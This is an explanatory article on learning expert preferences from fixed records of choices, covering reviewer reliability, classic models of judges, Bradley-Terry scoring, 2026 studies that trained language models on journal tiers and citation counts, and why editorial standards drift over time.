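# Learning expert preferences from a fixed record when tastes change over time

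## What a record of expert choices can hold

Preference learning means fitting a statistical model to people's past choices to predict which option they would prefer. It is most useful when experts make good judgments but struggle to explain them. For example, a journal editor might quickly choose one of two research ideas and say that it is more original. But last month she turned down an idea more original than either. She cannot say how much originality it takes to make up for a weak design, or when the data are good enough to make a dull question worth asking.

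Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Tacit judgement is the ability to distinguish better from worse without being able to state the rule. The sociologist Harry Collins later described collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group and which no single member holds in full. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) apply Collins's idea to academic publishing in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They argue that a field's sense of what makes a good paper lies in its editorial practices, and that no one editor or referee can fully explain it.

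An instruction conveys only the part of a judgement that someone has managed to put into words. "Prefer original and useful work" doesn't explain how to recognise originality in an abstract, or how much of it to trade for usefulness. When an editor chooses, she uses her whole judgement, including the parts she can't describe. If she takes an original idea with a shaky design over a solid, familiar one, her choice rules out any rule that always puts soundness first. A few thousand such choices rule out many more, and a model can fit the rules that remain without anyone stating them. Gong and colleagues gave eleven leading language models of early 2026 a set of criteria drawn from experts, and the models sorted management research ideas only slightly better than chance. A small model trained on past publication outcomes did far better.

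The drawback is that the record omits the reasons for each choice. An editor may have accepted a paper because a special issue had a gap, or because she recognised the author's name. The institutional trace, meaning the record of what an institution selected and at what rank, shows the same acceptance either way.

### Why noisy judges can leave an orderly record

One objection to learning from such records is that expert reviewers hardly agree with one another. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. They measured agreement partly by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The 26 kappa values averaged 0.17. If two reviewers each accept half of the manuscripts, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and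 a kappa of 0.17 raises that to only 58.5%. The true level may be even lower, because among the studies that used other measures of agreement, the larger ones reported less of it, which Bornmann and colleagues attributed to publication bias.

And yet journals do sort papers into tiers that people in a field recognise, and Gong and colleagues describe that sorting as consistent. Averaging explains most of the puzzle. Take 25 judges who each face the same yes-or-no question, each right 60% of the time, and each wrong independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are:

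P(majority right) = Σ (from k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.85

Here C(25, k) counts the ways to choose which k judges are right. Three such judges would reach only 65%, and 101 would reach about 98%. The improvement occurs even though no individual judge gets better, because their differing mistakes cancel out while their slight tendency towards the right answer adds up.

No journal sends a paper to 25 referees, so the gain in practice is smaller. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, had 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it lay between 0.18 and 0.29. For the average of all the reviews an application received, typically three to five, it rose to between 0.50 and 0.65. The Spearman-Brown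 formula links the two figures. If one review has reliability r, the mean of k reviews has

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the funder with the lowest single-review reliability, one review had a reliability of 0.18. Applications there averaged 4.58 reviewers, which gives a combined reliability of 0.50. The funder would need 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the level usually considered good. Removing a few erratic reviewers would not help much, because differences between individual reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in how far reviewers strayed from the group's mean.

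An individual decision is still fairly noisy even when a committee makes it. A model averages over decisions as well as judges, a benefit no single applicant gets. Suppose the record holds 1,000 choices between two ideas that differ only in originality, and editors have a 60% chance of picking the more original one each time. Each choice alone is weak evidence of a preference, but a total of about 600, give or take 15, leaves no real doubt that editors favour originality.

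All of this depends on the judges' errors being independent, because shared errors do not average out. For example, the 25 judges might still be right 60% of the time on average, but with accuracy that varies by case. On four cases in five, each judge is right 70% of the time. On the remaining fifth, which everyone in the field tends to misread, perhaps because the methods are unfamiliar, each judge is right only 20% of the time. The majority now gets about 79% of cases right instead of 85%, and a thousand more judges could not raise that above 80%, because on the misread fifth they would only make the wrong verdict more certain. A model trained on such a record learns the misreading, and nothing in the record shows that it is a mistake.

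### Models of judges before machine learning

The idea of fitting a formula to an expert is about a century old. In 1923, Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed using linear models to work out "what is on the corn judge's mind". The idea became famous later through the question of whether the formula could do better than the expert it copied.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this on 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from a standard personality questionnaire, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted their ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. The resulting 11 weights were a crude copy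 of how that psychologist combined the scores. Goldberg then compared the regression's predictions and the psychologist's ratings with the diagnoses.

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the truth, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The gap is small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When the weights were fitted on a tenth of the profiles and tested on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

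The reason is inconsistency. The same clinician, shown the same profile on a tired afternoon, gives a different rating, and that variation can only hurt accuracy. A regression keeps the average policy and drops the variation. Goldberg set this out with an equation from earlier work on judgement, in which the model's accuracy is G × Rₑ and the judge's is

G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

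Rₑ is how well any weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis, G is how closely the judge's weighted sum tracks the best one, and Rₛ is how closely the judge sticks to his own weighted sum. C measures his valid insight beyond a weighted sum, such as noticing a telling combination of scores. With Goldberg's averages, G × Rₑ is 0.31. Multiplying by an Rₛ of 0.77 lowers this by about 0.07, and the judge's extra insight adds about 0.05. A judge who had more of that insight, or who stuck more closely to his own weighted sum, would have beaten his model.

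Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings also removed the inconsistency. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the truth, better than the typical model, and a model fitted to the average rating did no better (0.33). Goldberg also quoted a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the model will weight it wrongly too.

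Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gathered five such comparisons and added a control that changes their interpretation. He and Bernard Corrigan had built models with random weights, fixing only the signs so that each feature counted in the right direction. They also tried weighting every feature equally. The figures below are average correlations with the true outcome.

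| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

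The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but models with random weights did about as well, and models with equal weights did better. Dawes explains that weighted sums of the same features tend to give similar results when their weights have the same signs. Even X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. The models benefited from the judges' knowledge of whether each feature counted for or against, and from applying it consistently, but the judges' exact weights added little.

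Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and the officers were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for their models. Goldberg corrected some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and found that 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

A model of taste may therefore outperform individual experts just by applying roughly the right considerations more consistently, without capturing their finer trade-offs. But these early models started from features that somebody had already chosen and measured, and Dawes thought experts excelled at that choosing and measuring. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression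 on the features the same doctors had coded did. An editor's research ideas come as prose, without scored features, so a model has to learn what to look for as well as how to combine it. There is also usually no later outcome to check the model against, so "better than the expert" means better at predicting what the institution chose.

### From choices to scores

Experts agree more on how ideas rank than on which tier each idea belongs in. When Gong and colleagues asked 48 journal editors and board members to place research ideas in four tiers, there was almost no agreement on the exact tier (a kappa of 0.047), but agreement rose to 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The panel shared a rough ranking but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places, which is one reason to learn from comparisons. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives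 a related reason, which is that no universal scale exists for scoring a single idea and comparing two is easier.

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a score s, and the chance that the chooser prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

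Suppose an editor's score for an idea is its novelty plus half its rigour. Idea A has novelty 2 and rigour 0.4, so it scores 2.2. Idea B has novelty 0.4 and rigour 2, so it scores 1.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that she picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69% of the time. With equal scores it would predict 50%.

Training starts from the recorded choices and searches for the weights that make them as probable as possible. If the editor picked A, training widens the gap a little, in proportion to the 31% chance the model had given B. If she picked B, training narrows the gap by more, in proportion to the 69% chance the model had given A. Choices that the current weights already predict well change them very little.

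The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons alone can therefore show that A is better than B, but not that A is good enough to publish. To show that, the record must also reveal a quality bar, the score an item must reach to be accepted or placed in a given tier.

### Snapshots and preference drift

Goldberg tested his models on profiles from the same collection he had fitted them on, rated by the same psychologists, but a model in use is applied to items that arrive after its record has closed. A snapshot is a record of expert choices that ends at a fixed date and gains no new entries during training. Preference drift is a change over time in what the same kind of expert would choose from the same options. If the journal starts to receive different ideas but its editors would rank any given pair as before, their preferences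 have not drifted.

Even a short record can span a change in how experts rate. Dawes wanted to compare an admissions committee's ratings of 111 graduate students with the faculty's later ratings of them, but could use only 23 students because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. A new scale is easy to spot once someone looks, but a change in what the committee valued would not have altered the form.

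If editors came to care more about rigour over some years, the score might become half the novelty plus the whole of the rigour. Idea A would then score 1.4 and idea B 2.2. Editors would pick A 31% of the time, but a model trained on the old snapshot would still predict 69%. The old and new scores are, up to a common factor, Dawes's two weighted sums, 2X + Y and X + 2Y. Across a pile of ideas in which novelty and rigour vary equally and independently, they would still correlate 0.80. The outdated model would therefore seem fairly accurate on the pile as a whole. Its errors would fall mainly on pairs where one idea is more novel and the other more rigorous, which are the pairs for which people want an expert's judgement.

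Collecting more choices from the same years does not fix this. Everyone in the snapshot applied the old standard, so they all err in the same direction relative to the new one. A larger snapshot only gives a more precise estimate of the old weights.

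## Training a model on past expert decisions

Two studies from 2026 trained language models on fixed records of scientific judgement. Gong and colleagues used the journals that social-science papers were published in. Tong and colleagues used citations to papers on arXiv, a public archive of research manuscripts. The two teams made different choices at almost every step, which affects what their models can judge.

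### Choosing the trace

Publication tier, the standing of the journal that published a paper, is the easiest record of expert decisions to get. It is public in nearly every field, and it reflects a decision that editors made about the paper itself. It is often the only record available. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) used publication decisions because finance and accounting journals keep their referee reports confidential.

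The drawback of publication records is that they omit rejections. A paper in a middling journal may have been rejected by three better ones or submitted there first, and the record doesn't distinguish the two cases. Ideas that no journal accepted are missing, so the lowest tier means "published in a minor journal", and the model is trained on no examples of ideas too weak to publish. If it is then given unscreened ideas, it will still place each one in a tier of published work.

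Citations reflect the judgment of a whole research community instead of a few referees. But they take years to accumulate, and Gong and colleagues object that they also depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. A reviewer also cannot see future citations when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing.

Review scores reflect expert judgement more directly, and when a conference publishes them, they can cover rejected papers too. But few fields outside computer science publish them, and reviewers of the same paper often disagree.

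Some researchers have used less common kinds of records. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, used expert recommendations of published articles on the platform H1 Connect. Training on labelled examples gave their best results, but accuracy fell sharply when models had to give fine-grained ratings instead of picking out good articles. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) labelled ideas by how well they later did on public benchmark leaderboards. Small models trained on these labels matched or beat much larger models without that training. Leaderboard results are objective, but they show which ideas worked, and experts may have chosen different ones beforehand.

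### Removing what gives the answer away

The model's input should contain only what an expert could have judged at the time. If the text names the journal, the model can learn to rank journals instead of ideas. Models already rely on such names without this training. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across four models, replacing a low-prestige journal with *Nature* moved ratings 5.7 times as much as changing the author's institution.

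Gong and colleagues had a language model rewrite each article as a pitch of 120 to 150 words, covering the problem, the gap in knowledge, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution. They told it to leave out the results, the journal and the authors, and not to improve a weak argument. The pitches still contained some clues. One sample pitch, about how recruiters react to video gaming on a CV, ends by mentioning a gap between the possible benefits of gaming skills and recruiters' biases. That gives away part of the finding, which nobody judging the idea in advance could have known.

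A pitch also leaves out most of the information about how well a study was carried out, which may put the paper in a better or worse journal than its idea alone would. Gong and colleagues conclude that even a perfect judge of ideas could not reach 100% on their test, and that the ceiling probably differs between fields, though they don't estimate it.

A pitch also leaves out much of what untrained models judge best. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to referee 276 papers from finance conferences, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher overall was 44% more likely to be published there. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. With GPT-5, correctness again predicted publication, while originality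 and significance did not. Only about 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, so the study could have missed a modest effect of originality. Still, it suggests that a test on bare ideas measures the kind of judgement untrained models are worst at.

### Labels, matched pairs and dates

Gong and colleagues turned publication records into labels by sorting journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They labeled each pitch with its journal's tier. In management, the team members who knew the field placed 19 journals themselves. In the other seven fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation figures and published journal rankings. The label describes the journal, so a weak paper in a top journal counts as exceptional.

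Tong and colleagues paired papers on the same narrow subject with similar dates, and labelled the one with more citations as preferred. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 75 citations fails the second condition, because the gap is only 25% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics.

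Matching stops the model from scoring well just by learning that older papers have more citations, or that papers in some subjects cite more heavily than others. But as with any record of comparisons, the model learns nothing about where the quality bar is. Dropping the near-ties also makes the task easier than real editorial work. The main test set was easier still, because the citation counts in each pair had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count.

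Every label needs a date so that researchers can reserve the latest decisions for testing and tell which period's standards the model has learned. Gong and colleagues tested only on articles published after 30 June 2025. Tong and colleagues trained on papers from 2024 or earlier and ran one of their tests on papers from 2025.

A publication date only approximates the date of the decision, which may have come many months earlier. A citation count needs two dates, the paper's publication date and the date of the count. Tong and colleagues counted around the end of 2025, when a paper from 2010 had been collecting citations for fifteen years and one from late 2024 for about a year. Both papers in a pair had equal time to collect citations, so the comparison is fair. But the label on a 2010 pair mixes the tastes of everyone who cited those papers over fifteen years, while the label on a 2024 pair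 reflects only their first reception.

### Two ways to train

Gong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of a language model on examples paired with the correct answer. Each example consisted of a short instruction, a pitch and one word, the tier. Training adjusts the model to make the correct word more probable by reducing

loss = −log P(correct tier | pitch)

If the model gives "strong" a probability of 0.3 when that is the right answer, the loss is 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.69. Training doesn't require the model to produce an explanation. After training, the model's prediction is whichever of the four tier words has the highest probability.

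They trained three small models in each field. Two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the third was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. In management they also trained the larger GPT-4.1. The 24 small models cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It does this eight times for every pair. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and training then compares each answer with the other seven:

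advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose six of the eight answers are right. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely, with a stronger effect for each wrong answer. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

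This method takes far more computing power, because the model has to write hundreds of words for every attempt. Tong and colleagues used 32 to 128 processors at a time, depending on the size of the model.

### How well the tier models did

Gong and colleagues tested each model on pitches it had not trained on, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. For each field, the table shows the best trained model and the best untrained model they tried.

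| Field | Training pitches | Best trained model | Best untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

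Training raised scores in all 24 combinations of small model and field, by 35 percentage points on average. Each test had 200 pitches, or 120 in management, so a score near 60% could be off by 7 to 9 points either way. Picking the best of several models on the same test also inflates the result a little. Each of these errors is much too small to explain a 35-point gain.

Fields with more training pitches did not necessarily get better results. Psychology had less than half as many as economics but scored 16 points higher, while business and finance ranked second to last with 4,550 pitches.

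Management is the only field with human scores for comparison. The 48 editors and board members averaged 36.2% accuracy individually, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where the vote was not tied. A second panel, of 174 junior researchers, averaged 31.7%, and its majority vote reached 40.8% on 103 untied pitches. Eleven leading language models from March 2026 averaged 31.1%. The best of the trained models, the smaller Qwen3, scored 59.2%.

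The comparison with experts favoured the model. Only about three experts rated each pitch, so taking their majority vote could average out little of the noise in their ratings. They were also asked whether an idea was good, but their answers were scored against the journal that had published it. And the model was trained on 4,479 examples of the team's tiers, while the experts had only short descriptions of them. A fairer comparison would first show the experts a few dozen labelled pitches. The score does show that the model predicts journal tiers from short pitches better than this panel did, but not that it is better at judging whether an idea is good.

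Experts and models also failed on different pitches. On the 89 pitches without a tie, at least one of the expert majority and a pair of trained models working together was right 77.5% of the time. Reaching that accuracy in practice would require knowing which to believe on each pitch, but the result suggests that each picks up something the other misses.

### When the model is sure

An editor with a large pile of submissions might let a trained model handle only the cases where its confidence is high. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the tier it predicts. In all 24 combinations, confidence was higher on average when the model was right than when it was wrong. The difference ranged from 0.07 in management to 0.24 in psychology.

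On the 10% of pitches where each model was most confident, accuracy averaged 94.6%, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. That 10% is only 20 pitches, or 12 in management. In management, accuracy fell to between 73% and 80% on the most confident quarter of pitches.

A model's confidence levels also need checking, since it can be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones and still be overconfident in both. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For GPT-4.1-nano, it averaged 0.09 across the eight fields after training. For the smaller Qwen3 in management, it was 0.36, even though that model had the best accuracy there. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without this training, had an error of 0.63, which corresponds to about 95% confidence with 32% accuracy. The human experts were only slightly more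 confident when they were right, averaging 3.58 on a five-point scale compared with 3.46 when they were wrong.

Agreement between models is another possible signal, but it can mislead. The four trained management models gave the same answer on 51 of the 120 pitches. Of those 51, they were right on all 14 that were truly exceptional but only 6 of the 12 that were truly strong. The models learned from the same record, so they can share its mistakes.

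### How well the citation model did

Tong and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 pairs of papers, showing each pair twice with the order reversed. A model scored only if it picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score zero. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after, but much of that rise must have come from the model no longer favouring one position.

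The larger models show more clearly what training added. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%, a difference of 11 pairs in 1,000. If the two models disagreed on 200 pairs, chance would often produce a gap of 14, so the test doesn't show which is better. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%, and the trained model did better in mathematics and physics.

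In an earlier version of the study, Tong and colleagues reported 80.6% for their model and 75.7% for the best untrained one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The lead has since shrunk from about five points to one as newer general models arrived. The two versions are not strictly comparable, because the same untrained Qwen3 scored differently in each.

The citation training also improved the model's performance on other traces. Without further training, it picked the better-reviewed of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before the citation training. These pairs were easy, though, because they were drawn from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions. On 160 pairs of papers from biology, a field absent from its training, its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%.

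### Written reasoning against direct answers

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on their management data, with models that wrote out their reasoning before naming a tier. This approach scored 40.3%, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for the four models that learned to answer directly. They take this as a sign that models learn tacit judgement more reliably from examples than from spelled-out reasoning.

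The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models differed in more than reasoning. They were built on different versions of Qwen3 and scored differently. A directly trained model gave its single most probable tier, while the 40.3% is an average over eight randomly sampled attempts. A model that gave the right tier on 60% of its attempts at every pitch would score 60% by averaging and 100% by taking its most common answer.

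The reward may also have hurt the model's test score. An exact answer earned 1, a neighbouring tier earned 0.3, and anything further away earned 0. Suppose a model gives a pitch a 36% chance of being exceptional, 32% strong, 20% fair and 12% limited. Answering "exceptional" earns 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.46 on average, while answering "strong" earns 0.32 + 0.3 × (0.36 + 0.20) = 0.49. The reward favours "strong" even though "exceptional" is more likely to be right and the test gave no credit for near misses.

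Tong and colleagues got good results with written reasoning, so using it does not prevent a model from learning this kind of judgment. But they did not compare it with direct training on the same pairs. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with and without extended reasoning on all 1,520 of their test pitches, and it scored 31.2% with reasoning and 32.3% without. Neither score is far above chance, which suggests that more reasoning does not make up for not knowing how a field sorts its papers. The test does not show whether reasoning would help a model that did know. On current evidence, direct fine-tuning is the sensible place to start for tier labels, mainly because it takes much less compute.

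### Taste, or knowing where the bar is

Untrained models do little better than guessing in Gong's tests, but the best of them matches a specialist in Tong's. These results seem to conflict, but the two studies used different traces and different tasks. Models had to assign a tier in one study and make a comparison in the other.

Gong and colleagues ran both tasks on management pitches. In the comparison task, the trained GPT-4.1 chose the pitch from the higher tier in 253 of 300 pairs, or 84.3%. It already scored 76.0% before training. GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% on pairs, although it put only 31.0% of pitches in the right tier.

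A model can rank ideas well and still get their tiers wrong. If a model put all 120 pitches in perfect order but called the top 60 exceptional and the bottom 60 strong, only the 30 exceptional pitches would get the right label. Its accuracy would be 25%, no better than guessing, even though it would get every comparison right. The untrained models made errors of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used "limited".

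A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's impression of a pitch is its true tier, on an evenly spaced scale, plus random noise with a normal distribution. Let d be the distance between neighbouring tiers, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. Then

P(ranking two pitches k tiers apart correctly) = Φ(k × d / √2)

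best possible tier accuracy = 1.5 × Φ(d / 2) − 0.5

The second formula assumes that the model puts each quality bar halfway between two tiers. Half of the 300 pairs were one tier apart. If the other half were two or three tiers apart in the proportions a random draw would give, the untrained model's 76.0% implies a d of about 0.63. With bars placed halfway, that model would have sorted about 44% of pitches into the right tier. The trained model's 84.3% implies a d of about 0.96 and a tier accuracy of about 53%, close to the 55.0% it scored.

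On these assumptions, training raised GPT-4.1's score from 25% to 55%, with nearly two-thirds of the gain coming from learning where the bars are and the rest from ranking better. This split is an inference from the two sets of scores. Gong and colleagues interpret the comparison test differently, as confirmation that training teaches a general sense of which ideas are better. Training did improve ranking, cutting errors from 72 to 47, which would rarely happen by chance. But the model had most of its ability to rank before training.

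Tong's results suggest the same. The trained judge served as a reward model (a model that scores items to match human preference) for teaching another model to propose research ideas. Three language models compared that model's proposals from before and after training, and preferred the later ones 81.5% of the time. The figure was already 73.0% when an untrained judge served as the reward model.

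There are two reasons for caution. First, comparing two pitches side by side may be easier than judging one alone, in which case better bars would not have raised the untrained model all the way to 44%. Second, the untrained models tested in *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) gave papers average scores of 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, which is far too generous, but their scores also correlated poorly with those of human reviewers. Misplaced bars cannot fully explain the poor correlation, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. These models must also have ranked papers poorly, or scored them in so narrow a range that the scores barely distinguished between them.

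An easy, direct test would be to rank the pitches with a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, cut the ranking into four equal groups and count how many pitches fall in the right tier. A score near 44% would mean that most of what fine-tuning adds to tier accuracy is calibration, while a score near 25% would mean that the fine-tuned model had learned far more about the ideas themselves.

### Topic, prestige and slow citations

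A model might also predict tiers from surface cues. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models have probably read a great deal about journal rankings, so they would not score near chance if surface cues were enough. They also point out that three quite different models all improved in every field. To test for dependence on wording, they gave the management models a 40-to-60-word version of each pitch that left out most of the framing. GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano dropped from 57.5% to 33.3%, so the small model had evidently learned something about how full pitches read.

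These replies do not address the possibility that the model judges pitches by topic. Shortening a pitch leaves its subject intact, and a model that has not been fine-tuned does not know which subjects go with which tier in this set of journals. Fine-tuning could teach it. In psychology, the "fair" tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and *Psychology of Women Quarterly*, and the "limited" tier includes *Ecopsychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model that learned to put happiness in "fair" and religion in "limited" would do well without judging any idea. Accuracy is also highest in psychology.

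Economics shows a similar pattern. The lower two tiers contain many specialised journals, on subjects such as health, agriculture and insurance mathematics. When the best model called a pitch "fair" or "limited", it was right more than 90% of the time. The five most prestigious journals and the tier below overlap more in subject, and the model was much worse at telling them apart. It recognised only 46% of the exceptional pitches. Gong and colleagues did not match pitches by topic, so it is only an inference that topic explains part of the high scores. This is less of a concern in management, where many journals cover similar ground.

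Models trained on management did poorly in the other seven fields. The three small models averaged 32% to 33%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 38%. The larger model, at least, may have learned some general sense of quality, but most of what the models learned is specific to management. They could have learned the field's taste or which topics go with which journals.

Tong and colleagues controlled for topic more directly. They built 245 pairs of papers with very similar titles and abstracts, and another 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, in the same quarter and subject. Training still improved their two main models by 8 to 12 points, so neither a famous author nor a fashionable subject can explain the whole gain. The prestige of the journal or conference may also contribute, because a paper that a leading conference accepts usually attracts more readers than a paper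 by the same author that it rejects.

Gong and colleagues accept that prestige shapes their own record as well. They describe publication tier as a stand-in for a field's evaluation, not a measure of merit, and warn that a model may inherit the field's preference for safe work and established approaches. Removing names from the pitch doesn't remove this preference, because it is already in the labels. The preference does little harm if the aim is to predict what journals will accept, but a model meant to find good ideas that journals overlook will tend to overlook them too.

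Citation counts can also mislead because some important papers are slow to attract notice. If citations are counted too early, a paper with 3 after one year and 200 after ten is labelled the worse of its pair. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling how citations grow over time. Matching papers by date gives both equal time to collect citations, but it cannot show which will still be cited in a decade. Waiting ten years to count would give better labels, but the training papers would then be ten years old.

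## Why expert standards change and which parts move

A model trained on a journal's decisions from 2015 learns the standards its editors applied then. If the journal has only become harder to get into since, its editors still rank ideas the same way, so the model can still rank them, although its cutoff for acceptance is now too low. If the editors have come to value different things, the model's ranking is wrong too.

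### More papers for the same places

The best-measured cause is competition for space. Card and DellaVigna (2013), in *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics*, studied the five most prestigious economics journals. Submissions rose from about 2,800 in 1990 to 5,800 in 2011, while the number of articles published fell from about 400 a year in the late 1970s to about 300 in 2011–12. Card and DellaVigna estimated that the journals' combined acceptance rate fell from around 15% to 6%, dividing each year's articles by the average number of submissions in the two years before.

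| Journal | Earlier acceptance rate | Rate in 2011–12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *American Economic Review* | 13.8% (1976–80) | 8.1% |
| *Econometrica* | 27.1% (1976–80) | 8.5% |
| *Journal of Political Economy* | 13.3% (1976–80) | 4.8% |
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 10.9% (early 1970s) | 3.5% |
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 16.9% (early 1980s) | 5.5% |

To estimate roughly how much this could raise the quality bar, suppose the journals take the best papers they receive, and submission quality follows a normal distribution that stays the same. Accepting the top 15% puts the bar 1.04 standard deviations above the average submission, and accepting the top 6% puts it at 1.55. A paper 1.3 standard deviations above average would have been accepted before but would be rejected now, even though reviewers would judge its quality to be the same.

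This inference assumes that the quality of submissions stayed the same. If the 3,000 extra papers were all too weak to publish, they would have halved the acceptance rate without raising the standard, and only the cut in the number of papers published would have raised it. Card and DellaVigna had no data on individual manuscripts, so they could not check. They do suggest that competition pushed authors to write better papers, because published papers grew from 16 to 45.5 standardised pages and longer papers attracted far more citations. But longer papers may attract citations for reasons other than quality. The standard may also have risen in management journals, where Gong and colleagues found that a model trained on older decisions classified too many recent pitches as exceptional.

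### Judges who see one another's choices

People also choose differently when they know what others have chosen. This is hard to study in a real market, because we can observe only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, therefore created eight parallel versions of the same market. Across two experiments, 14,341 people could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The first experiment showed the songs in random order, while the second sorted them by downloads, which made popularity harder to ignore.

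In both experiments, the hits were bigger in all eight worlds than among people choosing alone. A song's share of downloads also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the people choosing alone. Both effects grew when the site sorted the songs by popularity. The best songs, judged by the downloads of people choosing alone, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. One song that ranked 26th among people choosing alone came first in one world and 40th in another.

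The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so a model trained on one world's downloads would learn some of that world's chance outcomes as if they reflected taste. Influence can also make choices worse. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports a later, similar experiment in which distorted information about popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

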